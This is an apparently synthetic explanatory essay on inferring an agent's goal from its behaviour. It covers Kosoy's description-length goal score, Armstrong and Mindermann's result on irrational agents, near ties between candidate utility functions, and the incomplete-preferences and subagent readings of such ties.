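# Near-Tied Goal Explanations: One Goal, Several Goals or Internal Subagents

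## How a goal is read off a policy, and what counts as a near tie

People explain behaviour by naming goals. They say that a chess program gives up a bishop because it is trying to win, or that a bee visits a flower because it is after nectar. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this habit the intentional stance. An observer who takes it treats a system as though it had beliefs and desires, as long as doing so predicts what the system does. Decision theorists and economists use a stricter version, in which a goal is a *utility function* that gives each outcome (or each whole history of events) a number, higher for what the agent prefers. An agent pursues the goal by picking the actions with the highest expected number.

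Some researchers infer a system's goal from its behaviour. They search for a simple utility function that the behaviour serves well, and take the best one they find as the goal. Sometimes one function is clearly better than the rest. At other times two or more quite different functions are almost equally good, and then it is not obvious what the observer has learned. The near tie might come from a fault in the method, or it might reflect a fact about the system, for instance that it has no settled preference between two things or that it contains several goal-seeking parts.

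Much of the recent interest comes from AI researchers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, starts from the premise that an AI agent's safety depends on its goals and beliefs, and calls for definitions precise enough to make both measurable. Until such definitions exist, researchers measure things such as an AI system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which it still succeeds about half the time. This measure doesn't describe the system's goals.

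### Why "optimal for some utility" is an empty description

A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action in every situation it could meet. A thermostat's policy, for example, includes what it would do at temperatures the room has never reached. If an observer knows the complete policy, the obvious test for a goal is whether the policy is optimal for some utility function, meaning that no other policy would do better on that function.

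Every policy passes this test. For any policy, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to a history in which each action is the one the policy would take, and 0 to every other history. The policy is optimal for that function by construction. This is true even of a rock, whose policy is to do nothing. A simpler function gives 0 to every history, which makes every policy optimal because they all score the same.

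Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into two unknowns, a reward function (a utility function that assigns a value at each step) and a *planner* (the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward into actions). They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and simply outputs the policy.

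The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. An exact measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. Its ideal form is called Kolmogorov complexity, written K. A million zeros have a small K because a one-line loop prints them. A list of a million coin flips almost surely has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. K depends on the programming language, but its values in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, which can be large.

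Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the goal. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so the pair cannot be much shorter to describe than the policy itself. The empty explanations are only a few bits longer than the policy. One pairs a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, and another pairs a reward of 0 with a planner that has the whole policy written into it. A sensible account of what a person wants and where that person goes wrong cannot be much shorter than these, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be a good deal longer. Reversing the sign of the reward and changing the planner to match gives exactly the opposite goal, with the same behaviour and nearly the same length. They concluded that an observer needs assumptions about the system's rationality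 or its values that cannot be learned from behaviour alone.

### The goal score

Vanessa Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), argued the opposite: behaviour can reveal a goal if the observer compares the right two lengths. Armstrong and Mindermann had looked at the total length of an explanation. Kosoy takes a difference instead, between the length of the simplest behaviour that serves a goal equally well and the length of the goal. For a policy π and a fixed prior ζ, the measure is

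$$g_0(\pi) \;=\; \sup_{U}\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}(U)\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}(U)} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U)\Big)$$

The prior ζ gives a probability to each environment the agent might be in, with more weight on simple ones. 𝔼(U) with the subscript ζπ is the average utility that π achieves across those environments. The "min" is the length of the shortest policy π′ that achieves at least as much on U as π does. Subtracting K(U), the length of the utility function, gives the *goal score* of U for π. The "sup" (supremum, in practice the highest value) covers every utility function that a program can compute, so g₀ is the highest goal score among them.

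The first term measures how hard it is to do that well. If a policy plays chess badly, some trivial policy loses just as often, so the minimum falls to a few bits and "win at chess" scores poorly. If it plays superbly, no simple policy does as well, but the rule for what counts as winning is still short, so the goal scores well. The first term cannot exceed K(π), because a policy always does as well as itself. On this basis, Kosoy suggests reading the score intuitively as the portion of a policy's description that goes into its agency.

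Both empty utilities now score about zero. The contrived function that rewards exactly what π does has to contain a copy of π, so it takes about K(π) bits to describe. The shortest policy that satisfies it is π itself, also K(π) bits, so the two terms roughly cancel. The constant function takes very few bits, but every policy does equally well on it, including "always take the first action", so the first term is tiny too. A goal scores high only when it has a short description and any policy that does as well on it as π needs a long description.

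The online essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines a similar measure, *telos*, as the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behaviour optimises. Any behaviour optimises a constant function, so to keep that function from always counting as the simplest, the essay adds to each function's complexity the number of bits needed to single out the actual behaviour from all those that optimise the function.

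The fixed prior in g₀ is a simplification. Kosoy's full measure varies the prior as well as the goal, and uses the best pairing of a goal with a set of beliefs. This adds a second source of ambiguity, since a person who never opens a certain door may dislike what is behind it or may believe that nothing is there. With the prior fixed, any remaining ambiguity is about the goal.

K is an idealisation. No program can compute it exactly, and it counts a program's length but ignores its running time. "Try every plan and take the best one for U" is a short program, even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. Under K alone, the shortest program for a policy that does well on U may therefore be only a little longer than U plus this search routine, so very capable policies can get modest scores. Kosoy expects to replace K with a complexity measure that also counts the computing resources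 a program uses.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, argue that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute in realistic settings, and propose a measure that is easier to compute. It is the ratio of two probabilities. The first is the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and the second is the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each, computed optimal policies for half of them, assigned random policies to the other half, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most informative feature was whether the policy got stuck in self-loops, staying in one state forever. The ratio gives a degree of goal-directedness without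 identifying a goal, so it cannot produce a tie between two goals.

### Two goals for one policy

The number g₀ has the same limitation until someone looks at which function produced it. Kosoy says that the candidates for a policy's utility function are all those that attain the supremum, or at least come close to it. Near ties matter because functions that only come close also count as candidates.

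In an example with invented numbers, a gathering robot works in a world where apples and water always lie together. Its policy takes 180 bits to describe. The utility function "apples collected" takes 30 bits, and "water collected" takes 31. No policy shorter than 180 bits does as well on either utility function.

| Utility function | Its length in bits | Shortest policy that does as well | Goal score |
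|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the robot does | about 180 | 180 | about 0 |
| Zero for everything | about 5 | about 5 | about 0 |
| Apples | 30 | 180 | 150 |
| Water | 31 | 180 | 149 |

If nothing else scores higher, g₀ is 150. By this measure the robot is strongly goal-directed, because 150 of its 180 bits go into its agency. But the evidence that it has *a* goal (150 bits) is far stronger than the evidence about *which* goal it has (one bit).

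A *near tie* occurs when two or more different utility functions have goal scores for one policy that differ by only a few bits. Utility functions that differ only in scale don't count as different, since doubling every number in a utility function, or adding 7 to each, leaves every preference unchanged. Wanting apples and wanting water do count as different goals, because a robot that wanted apples and a robot that wanted water would go to different hills if the apples were on one and the water on another. The illustration deliberately leaves out such worlds, but Kosoy's own prior would give some weight to every environment that a program can simulate, including the two hills, and a policy in the full sense already contains what the robot would do there.

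Armstrong and Mindermann, who build on a classification by Amin and Singh, consider the ambiguity of scale unproblematic. They think the apples-and-water ambiguity can be resolved by observing optimal behaviour across a wide enough class of environments, but that the ambiguity from not knowing how rational the system is cannot be resolved. Resolving the apples-and-water ambiguity requires demanding conditions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle if the observer sees everything, the agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can freely design those environments and test the agent in them. Real systems and observers rarely come close to meeting these conditions.

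### Bits as odds

How much one bit matters depends on the link between code length and probability. Grünwald explains in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that for any probability distribution there is a code in which an outcome of probability P takes −log₂ P bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three, so each extra bit halves the probability. In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li connect this to Bayes's rule through a "universal" prior based on K, which gives a hypothesis a starting probability of roughly 2 to the power −K.

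The same conversion works for goals. It appears in PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), Kosoy's proposal for an AI that would work out the utility functions of the humans who came before it and act on them. In that scheme the probability of a utility function U, given a policy π, is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big(\pi' \text{ does at least as well as } \pi \text{ on } U\big)}$$

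The numerator is larger for shorter goals. The denominator is the chance that a policy drawn at random from a distribution ξ would do at least as well, so a smaller chance gives the goal more weight. If ξ also favours short programs, most of this chance comes from π′, the shortest policy that does at least as well, and the denominator is about 2 to the power −K(π′). The goal's weight is then about 2 raised to the goal score.

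Apples therefore get a weight of 2¹⁵⁰ and water 2¹⁴⁹. The odds are 2 to 1 for apples, which means probabilities of two-thirds and one-third if there are no other candidates. A gap of three bits gives odds of 8 to 1, and a gap of ten bits gives 1,024 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so although 3,000 and 2,990 are closer in percentage terms than 150 and 149, the leader in the first pair is about a thousand times likelier than the runner-up. The "few" in the definition of a near tie has no exact cutoff. The runner-up has a real chance at a gap of one, two or three bits, but at ten it matters only to someone for whom a mistake would be very serious.

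These odds hold only if ξ favours short programs. Suppose instead that ξ gave every sequence of actions the same probability, and that the robot took 1,000 steps with four possible actions at each. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ such sequences, so a random one copies the robot exactly with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and the contrived utility, at 180 bits, would get a weight of 2¹⁸²⁰. The apple utility would get a higher weight only if fewer than 2¹⁵⁰ sequences gathered as many apples. If the robot's route had 150 places where left-then-right worked as well as right-then-left, those swaps alone would give 2¹⁵⁰ sequences, and the apple utility would get less weight than "exactly what the robot does".

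Replacing the chance with the single shortest program is also an approximation. It doesn't affect the comparison between apples and water, because any policy that gathers as many apples also gathers as much water, so the chance in the denominator is the same for both goals. The approximation can change the result when different policies serve the two goals. If four policies of 180 bits did as well on one goal and only one did as well on the other, the first goal's score would fall by two bits, enough to overturn a one-bit lead. Kosoy lists it as an open problem whether the two ways of scoring always agree to within a constant.

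Often the observer has only a record of choices, not the full policy. The same arithmetic then applies to total description lengths, which are the bits for the utility function plus the bits for the record given that function. Suppose the robot's owner logs 40 choices, and each of the two goals assigned a probability of 0.8 to every choice the robot made. Each choice then takes 0.32 bits to encode and the whole record about 13, so the total is 43 bits with apples and 44 with water, again a gap of one bit. Another 40 choices of the same kind would add 13 bits to both totals and leave the odds at 2 to 1, although ordinarily, as Vitányi and Li explain, a growing body of data outweighs the prior.

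A result like 150 against 149 can be read in four ways. First, the measure may be flawed, and the robot may have a single goal that a better measure or a wider set of environments would identify. Kosoy's conjectures about when a policy determines its utility function suggest this reading. Second, the robot may have incomplete preferences, so that it leaves some mixtures of apples and water unranked rather than ranking them as equal. Third, the robot may contain subagents, which are parts that each pursue their own goal, or *shards*, which are learned influences on its decisions that are active only in some contexts. Fourth, there may be no further fact to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a similar view, holding that a claim about goals expresses only how well a formal model fits a system, so two models that fit equally well would be equally right.

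## The view that a near tie is a flaw in the measure

On the measurement view, the gathering robot has one goal, even though two candidate goals score 150 and 149. The observer ends up with two candidates because the score also depends on factors such as the notation, the programming language and the range of situations it covers. Similarly, two thermometers in a room with one temperature can read 20 and 68 because one is in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

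Vanessa Kosoy has done the most to defend this view. One of her arguments that there is a goal to find is based on influence. Suppose a system can choose among several probability distributions over outcomes. If it picks one that amounts to a lottery over two of the others, it gives up influence by leaving to chance something it could have decided. For example, a robot that could go for apples or for water might flip a coin instead. Kosoy argues that a highly influential system wouldn't do this. If such a system has finitely many options, it follows that some utility function ranks its choice strictly above all the others.

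The argument supplies more than one utility function. If the robot picks apples over water and over nothing, values of 1 for apples, 0.9 for water and 0 for nothing fit its choice, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. A defender of the measurement view therefore has to explain where the extra functions come from and why they don't matter.

### Different functions, same preferences

Some extra functions come from rescaling. Suppose "apples collected" takes 30 bits and "twice the apples, plus 7" takes 36. Their goal scores are 150 and 144, but they rank all options, including gambles, in the same order. The definition of a near tie already excludes such pairs, but a program that searches for high-scoring functions will keep returning them unless it is written to merge them.

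Only some changes of scale leave all the robot's choices the same. Suppose the robot values getting nothing at 0, a pear at 0.6 and an apple at 1. It then prefers a sure pear to a coin flip between an apple and nothing, which is worth 0.5 on average. Squaring the values keeps the three outcomes in the same order but lowers the pear to 0.36, so the robot now prefers the coin flip. An observer can therefore tell the two functions apart only from choices that involve chance.

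Another kind of extra function appears when the observer infers rewards step by step. Take a reward function R that gives a number for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and let the agent discount each later step by a factor γ below 1. *Potential shaping* picks any function Φ of the state, with value zero where the task ends, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') \;=\; R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

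Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this change never alters which policies are optimal, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

For example, a robot can reach an orchard over a bridge or through a ford, and the episode ends at the orchard. The first step earns nothing on either route. The second earns 10 from the bridge and 6 from the ford. With γ = 0.9, the bridge route is worth 9 and the ford route 5.4. If Φ is 20 at the ford and zero everywhere else, stepping into the ford earns 0.9 × 20 = 18, and stepping out of it earns 6 − 20 = −14. The ford route is still worth 18 − 0.9 × 14 = 5.4, and the robot still takes the bridge, though someone reading these rewards might think that it likes being in the ford and dislikes leaving.

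The extra terms always cancel in this way, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the robot's actions can't change. If we score utility functions over whole histories, as Kosoy does, shaping therefore adds a constant and is another case of rescaling.

### Differences that the behaviour never reaches

Suppose the robot never presses a certain red button. One utility function counts apples, and another does the same but gives zero to any history in which the robot presses the button. The robot does equally well on both, and if its policy is optimal for the first, it is also optimal for the second, because the exception can only make the alternatives worse. If the exception takes 12 extra bits to write down, the scores are 150 and 138, and the plain goal is favored by about 4,000 to 1. If the language can describe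 the button very briefly, the two goals nearly tie.

Skalse and colleagues describe a related ambiguity in environments with random outcomes. Suppose a robot pulls a lever that yields an apple or a pear with equal probability. The lever's average reward is 5 if each fruit is worth 5, and also if the apple is worth 10 and the pear 0, so watching the robot pull the lever can't show which rewards it has. Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. This one is harmless to an observer who only wants to run the same lever, but it matters to one who wants to know what the robot would do in a fruit shop.

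This is a problem for the measurement view. Rescaled and shaped functions are the same goal written differently, but the lever functions are different goals that the environment happens not to separate, as are apples and water. If that second kind of tie is a flaw in the measure, then a better measure would cover more situations. Kosoy's does, at least on paper, because its prior is very broad.

### The choice of programming language

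Changing the programming language can reverse a narrow lead, even though the robot hasn't changed. In one language, "apples" takes 30 bits and "water" takes 31, so the odds are 2 to 1 for apples. In a second language, which has a built-in command for water, "apples" takes 33 bits and "water" takes 29, so the odds are 16 to 1 for water.

If a utility function's description length never differs by more than c bits between two languages, switching languages can change the gap between two utility functions by at most 2c bits. When c is 5, a switch could reverse a lead of one bit but not a lead of 12. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that c can be arbitrarily large, and that a perverse language could encode any favoured explanation as the single digit 0. How to define a reasonable language is an old open problem.

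*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses the same dependence on language in priors that favour short programs, and the standard response that different priors of this kind converge as data accumulates. That response doesn't help when the apple and water explanations predict every choice equally well, because observing more choices then doesn't change the odds set by the language.

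Kosoy accepts that, for an arbitrary policy, the inferred goal may change with the language. She writes that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. Her claim is about policies with very high goal scores, for which she expects the inferred goal to be stable.

### Kosoy's uniqueness conjectures

She has put this expectation into mathematical form twice. The earlier version, in a short note, concerns a goal U together with beliefs ζ, and uses a measure of intelligence g that works much like the goal score. Choose any such pair and any small tolerance ε. The conjecture is that some threshold g exists with the following property. If a policy scores at least g for (U, ζ), and also scores at least g for some rival pair (Ũ, ζ̃), then

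$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\tilde\pi^*}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi^*}[U] - \varepsilon$$

Here π\* is an optimal policy for the original pair and π̃\* an optimal policy for the rival. Rival functions may exist at high intelligence, but someone who mistook one for the true goal and pursued it perfectly would lose almost nothing by the standard of the true goal. If apples and water both scored above the threshold for the robot, a perfect water-gatherer would also collect nearly every apple.

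A reader objected that this doesn't allow anyone to infer U from behaviour. Kosoy replied that she didn't need to infer it, only to produce behaviour that serves the unknown U. She also thought that the formal statement was false as written, but that another version might work.

The 2023 version is stricter, because it compares the functions themselves. It fixes the prior and considers AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. Kosoy calls two utility functions u and v *locally equivalent* if around every infinite history x there is a neighbourhood in which

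$$u(y) = \alpha\, v(y) + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

A neighbourhood contains all histories that share a long enough opening with x. So once enough of the history has passed, the two functions differ only in scale, though the scale may depend on the opening. The conjecture was that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, those functions are locally equivalent. Kosoy asked only for local agreement because she expected that small changes to a limited number of rewards might leave the best policy unchanged.

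A commenter suggested that changing the value of some weird Go position from −1 to −1.01 would leave the winning strategy the same if good play never came near that position. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" and gave a cleaner counterexample. In it, U₁ can be any utility function, and U₂ is the same except that it is zero after some action the policy never takes, as in the red button example. The policy is optimal for both functions, but if U₁ varies after that action, no positive α and constant β will match them.

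She suggested four repairs:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes, so that the function can't mention the untaken action.
- Use *instrumental* reward functions, which depend on what the agent believes about how the world would respond to its future actions.
- Compare the two functions only along histories that the policy actually produces. Kosoy warns that this may be too weak for her purpose, which is to build an AI that pursues a person's goals better than the person does and so has to know what the person would want in places they never reach.
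- Require the policy to be optimal even after moves it wouldn't make. It is unclear how to extend this to agents of finite intelligence.

Another commenter then objected to the first repair, in the comments on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, a copy of Kosoy's essay on the forum LessWrong. Imagine an agent with two buttons and a lamp that shows green or red. Let k be the number of greens before the first red. The utility functions 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and 1 − 3⁻ᵏ both depend only on observations. If the prior favours worlds in which the left button produces green, "always press left" is optimal for both functions.

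The functions aren't locally equivalent near the history of endless green, though. Both equal 1 at that history, so matching them there requires α + β = 1. Matching them at a run of n greens as well requires α = (3/2)ⁿ, which is 1.5 for one green, 2.25 for two and 3.375 for three, so no single α works for every long run.

The two functions also imply different attitudes to risk, so they are more than different notations. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure run of two greens and a gamble with a 60% chance of endless green and a 40% chance of just one. The first function assigns 0.75 to the sure run and 0.8 to the gamble, so an agent with that function would gamble. The second assigns them about 0.89 and 0.87, so an agent with that function would take the sure run. An agent that can press left forever never faces this choice.

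The commenter who proposed this counterexample also pointed out a weakness in it. "Always press left" is a very short policy, so its goal score is tiny, and Kosoy had wanted to make a claim about agents whose scores grow without limit. The commenter suspected that the problem would survive in that case but couldn't construct an example. As of August 2026, Kosoy had not replied in the thread. Her essay now marks the conjecture as false and says that other versions might be true.

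### What later theorems establish

There are proofs of uniqueness in a narrower setting, where the observer knows how the environment works and knows that the agent is noisy in a specific way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often but not always. If Q(s, a) is the total value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on in the same manner, their formula for the choice probabilities implies

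$$\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p(b\mid s)} \;=\; \frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\beta}$$

where β sets the amount of noise. An agent that always takes the better option reveals only which one is better. A noisy agent also reveals by how much. If it picks a 88% of the time and b 12%, and β is 1, the gap in value is about 2.

For such agents, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited data identifies the reward only up to potential shaping. If the reward depends only on the state, and the environment's transitions meet a further condition, only an added constant remains unknown. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend results of this kind to infinite sets of states and actions, with a second exception for changes on paths that the policy never takes. The same ambiguities defeated or weakened Kosoy's conjecture, and they are the only ones left in this setting. This is good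 evidence for the measurement view, since shaping doesn't change the agent's goal.

The same paper shows that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number n of demonstrations grows. But this support is limited, because the measure counts error in each combination of weights only as much as that combination affects the behaviour. In the robot example, with one weight for apples and another for water, weights of 10 and 3 predict the same behaviour as 3 and 10 because apples and water always lie together. More demonstrations therefore give a better estimate of the total, 13, but no information about how it is split between the two.

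### A goal and its opposite

All these theorems assume that the observer already knows how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without this assumption, the observer can't use simplicity to tell a sensible planner and reward from the empty explanations or from the opposite goal.

Their argument depends on a programming language in which a few operations, such as running a planner on a reward and reversing a sign, take at most c bits to write, where c is small. An empty explanation is then at most c bits longer than the shortest explanation, and "wants to lose and picks the worst way of doing it" is within c bits of "wants to win and plays well".

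Armstrong and Mindermann prove these two points, given such a language. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the empty ones, because a sensible account of a person has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants, and human biases are intricate. For example, the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number shifts how much people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference. However, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may itself run a sensible planner on a sensible reward, in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as any other. Even then, its mirror image would be only c bits longer.

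Kosoy's reply, the goal score, already rules out the empty explanations, which score near zero. The reversed goal is a harder test, since "fewest apples" is nearly as short as "most apples". If describing it takes 32 bits, its score is the length of the shortest policy that avoids apples at least as well as the robot does, minus 32. The robot is very good at gathering apples, so standing still avoids them better, and "stand still" takes perhaps 5 bits. The reversed goal therefore scores 5 − 32 = −27, compared with 150 for "most apples", and the near tie becomes a gap of 177 bits.

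The reply works for the robot by crediting a goal only when the behaviour serves that goal well. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what counts as rational that can't be learned from observation. The assumption is reasonable for a skilled chess program, but it works less well for a man who wants to be rich and spends every evening at the slot machines. Staying at home would leave him richer, so "get rich" scores very low, and "play slot machines as often as possible" may well beat it. Kosoy thinks we shouldn't read such behaviour as a basic fact about what people want, because people who learn that they are acting irrationally tend to change. That may be right, but we can't tell the man's goal from his mistake using the score alone.

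Another measure produces an exact tie between a goal and its opposite. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, by how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a utility function U, they take every level of expected utility that is possible in the environment, from the worst to the best. At each level they find the most random policy that achieves it, on the principle that a model shouldn't assume more than it has to. MEG is the accuracy of the best of these models minus the accuracy of guessing at random. For a single decision with N options,

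$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) \;=\; \max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log m(a\mid s)\big] \;-\; \log\tfrac{1}{N}$$

where m ranges over the model policies.

The running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69.

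If the mouse's goal is instead to avoid the cheese, the models again cover every level of success, including levels far below chance, so one of them describes a mouse that tries to avoid cheese and fails 80% of the time. That model makes the same predictions as before, so MEG is again 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying U by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves MEG unchanged. They note this consequence and propose making the score negative whenever the policy does worse on U than random behaviour would. Seeking cheese then scores 0.19 and avoiding it scores −0.19.

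The measure clearly caused this tie, since changing a sign removed it and the mouse stayed the same. But the correction doesn't remove every tie. If a coin always lay under the cheese, "get the coin" would also score 0.19, with or without the correction.

### Several agents acting as one

Another objection to Kosoy is that a person may not have one goal, because people may consist of several coexisting agents or want different things at different times. She answers that the theory might have to expand to cover such cases, but might cover them already. Several agents could behave as one through *superrationality*, in which reasoners who know they think alike each choose as if for all of them. Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on group choice, is a related reason to expect a group to look like one agent.

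Part of her reply is that she prefers to begin with the simplest model, a human with one goal, and add to it only when it fails. She compares a person's values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She doesn't think philosophical argument alone can settle whether people are single agents, and would rather develop the theory and check it against cognitive science.

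This is a good reason to study the one-goal case first, but it is weak evidence about any particular near tie, because Kosoy says only that several agents *may* act as one. If they did, the observer should find a single combined goal, such as a weighted sum of apples and water, that explains the behaviour better than either goal alone. Her suggestion would not lead us to expect two separate goals scoring 150 and 149 with no combination scoring higher.

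She suspects that the utility function "becomes somewhat ambiguous" when g is finite, meaning that the agent's ability is limited. In her proposal for an AI that assists humans, she thinks the AI could probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by some cautious rule. Elsewhere she notes that an observer can presumably infer the goal almost perfectly only when the agent is close to optimal, and such an agent needs no help. For a weaker agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the helper gains by pursuing it more skilfully.

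### What the view predicts

If near ties come from limited ability and limited observation, they should shrink as agents become more capable. For example, a simple robot might head for the nearest patch of green in a world where apples and water usually lie together. Its policy takes 60 bits, and no shorter policy gathers as much of either. Apples score 60 − 30 = 30 and water scores 60 − 31 = 29. A much better apple-gatherer might have a policy of 900 bits, with no shorter policy gathering as many apples. Apples would then score 900 − 30 = 870. Because this robot walks past water whenever the apples are elsewhere, a simpler policy of perhaps 400 bits collects just as much water, so water scores only 400 − 31 = 369. The lead for apples grows from one bit to 501, far more than most changes of programming language could undo.

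The prediction depends on environments where pursuing the two goals requires different behaviour. If apples and water lay together in every environment the measure covered, greater skill would raise both scores equally, perhaps to 870 and 869, and the gap would stay at one bit. A robot that learned to gather in such environments might pursue either apples or water after leaving them. AI researchers study this problem as goal misgeneralisation.

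The prediction also needs a measure that rises with ability, and g₀ may not do so because K ignores running time. Kosoy accepts this and calls the version based on K a toy model. In that version, two goals could remain nearly tied in an extremely capable agent just because its program is short. Her view implies that the tie should break as the agent improves under the replacement she plans. If a tie persisted under that replacement even in environments where the two goals favor different actions, it would be evidence against her view.

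## The view that a near tie shows incomplete preferences

Apples and water may come out nearly equal because the robot doesn't rank them against each other. In that case it is a mistake to ask which function is its real goal, because only the two together describe it correctly. The robot prefers one option to another when at least one function ranks it higher and neither ranks it lower. If the functions rank two options in opposite orders, the robot has no preference between them. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*.

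### No preference and indifference

Suppose a robot stands at a fork with 10 apples to the left and 10 litres of water to the right, and over many trials it goes each way half the time. It may be indifferent, meaning it ranks the two as exactly equal, or it may not rank them at all.

The *small-improvement test* separates these cases by adding an eleventh apple on the left. If the robot values 10 apples exactly as much as the water, and 11 apples more than 10, then it values 11 apples more than the water and should now always go left. If it still splits its trips evenly, it wasn't indifferent. The observer should also check that the robot takes 11 apples over 10 when those are the only options, to confirm that the extra apple matters to it.

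Real agents make mistakes, which makes the result less clear, but the test still works. A noisy robot might pick 11 apples over 10 only 73% of the time. If it values 10 apples and the water equally, it should also pick 11 apples over the water about 73% of the time. A robot that doesn't rank apples against water should still pick the 11 apples only about 50% of the time. A hundred trials would usually be enough to tell the two robots apart.

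Some agents that lack a preference between two options keep whichever they already have rather than choosing at random. For example, a robot of this kind turns down 11 litres of water when it has 10 apples, and turns down 11 apples when it has 10 litres of water. A robot that was indifferent between 10 apples and 10 litres of water would accept both trades.

### The pizza agent

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent of this second kind. It prefers pepperoni, mushroom or both on its pizza to plain cheese, and it prefers both toppings to either one alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it has. These preferences form a graph, with arrows from cheese to each single topping and from each single topping to both. The agent prefers one pizza to another if a path of arrows leads from the other pizza to that one. No path leads from pepperoni to mushroom or back.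 The graph also has no loops, so nobody can charge the agent for a series of trades that returns it to the pizza it started with.

Several utility functions fit this graph. In the first two columns below, each pizza's utility is its position in an order consistent with all the arrows.

| Pizza | Mushroom above pepperoni | Pepperoni above mushroom | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
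| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first two functions match every preference the agent has. They differ only on pepperoni versus mushroom, where the agent has no preference. Wentworth objects that choosing one of them treats the missing preference as a fact the observer hasn't discovered yet.

The last two columns describe the agent as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom. A swap from pepperoni to mushroom lowers the first member's number from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes it, and the second member vetoes the reverse swap. Neither objects to adding a topping. Writing the preferences down as a committee doesn't settle whether its members are real parts of the agent.

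The *order dimension* of a preference graph is the number of members in the smallest committee that reproduces those preferences. For the pizza agent it is two, because a single member would have to rank pepperoni and mushroom or treat them as equal. Wentworth notes that a finite committee is always enough for a finite number of options, though an infinite number may need an infinite committee.

With only these four pizzas, however, the case against indifference is weak. A function that gives 0 to cheese, 1 to each single topping and 2 to both also fits every arrow. The agent's refusal to swap is the only sign that it isn't indifferent, and a slight reluctance to trade would explain that too. The case is stronger if we add a fifth pizza, pepperoni with extra pepperoni, which the agent prefers to ordinary pepperoni but won't trade for mushroom in either direction. A single function would then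 have to give mushroom the same value as both pepperoni pizzas, which is impossible because their values differ, but a committee of two could still explain the agent's choices.

### A set of utility functions in place of one

Wentworth's argument leaves out chance, but economists have a theorem that includes it, at least when the probabilities are known. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book set out the standard theory of expected utility, had already conceded that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They suggested that utility might then be a list of numbers, but didn't work this out.

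In 1962, Robert Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives p a higher expected value than q whenever the agent prefers p to q. A higher value doesn't imply a preference, because the function also gives different values to many pairs that the agent doesn't rank. The 2002 draft of the later theorem, signed "Manolo Sr.", points out that nobody can recover the agent's preferences from such a function. An observer who reports only the best-scoring utility function has the same problem, because readers can't tell which of its rankings are the agent's.

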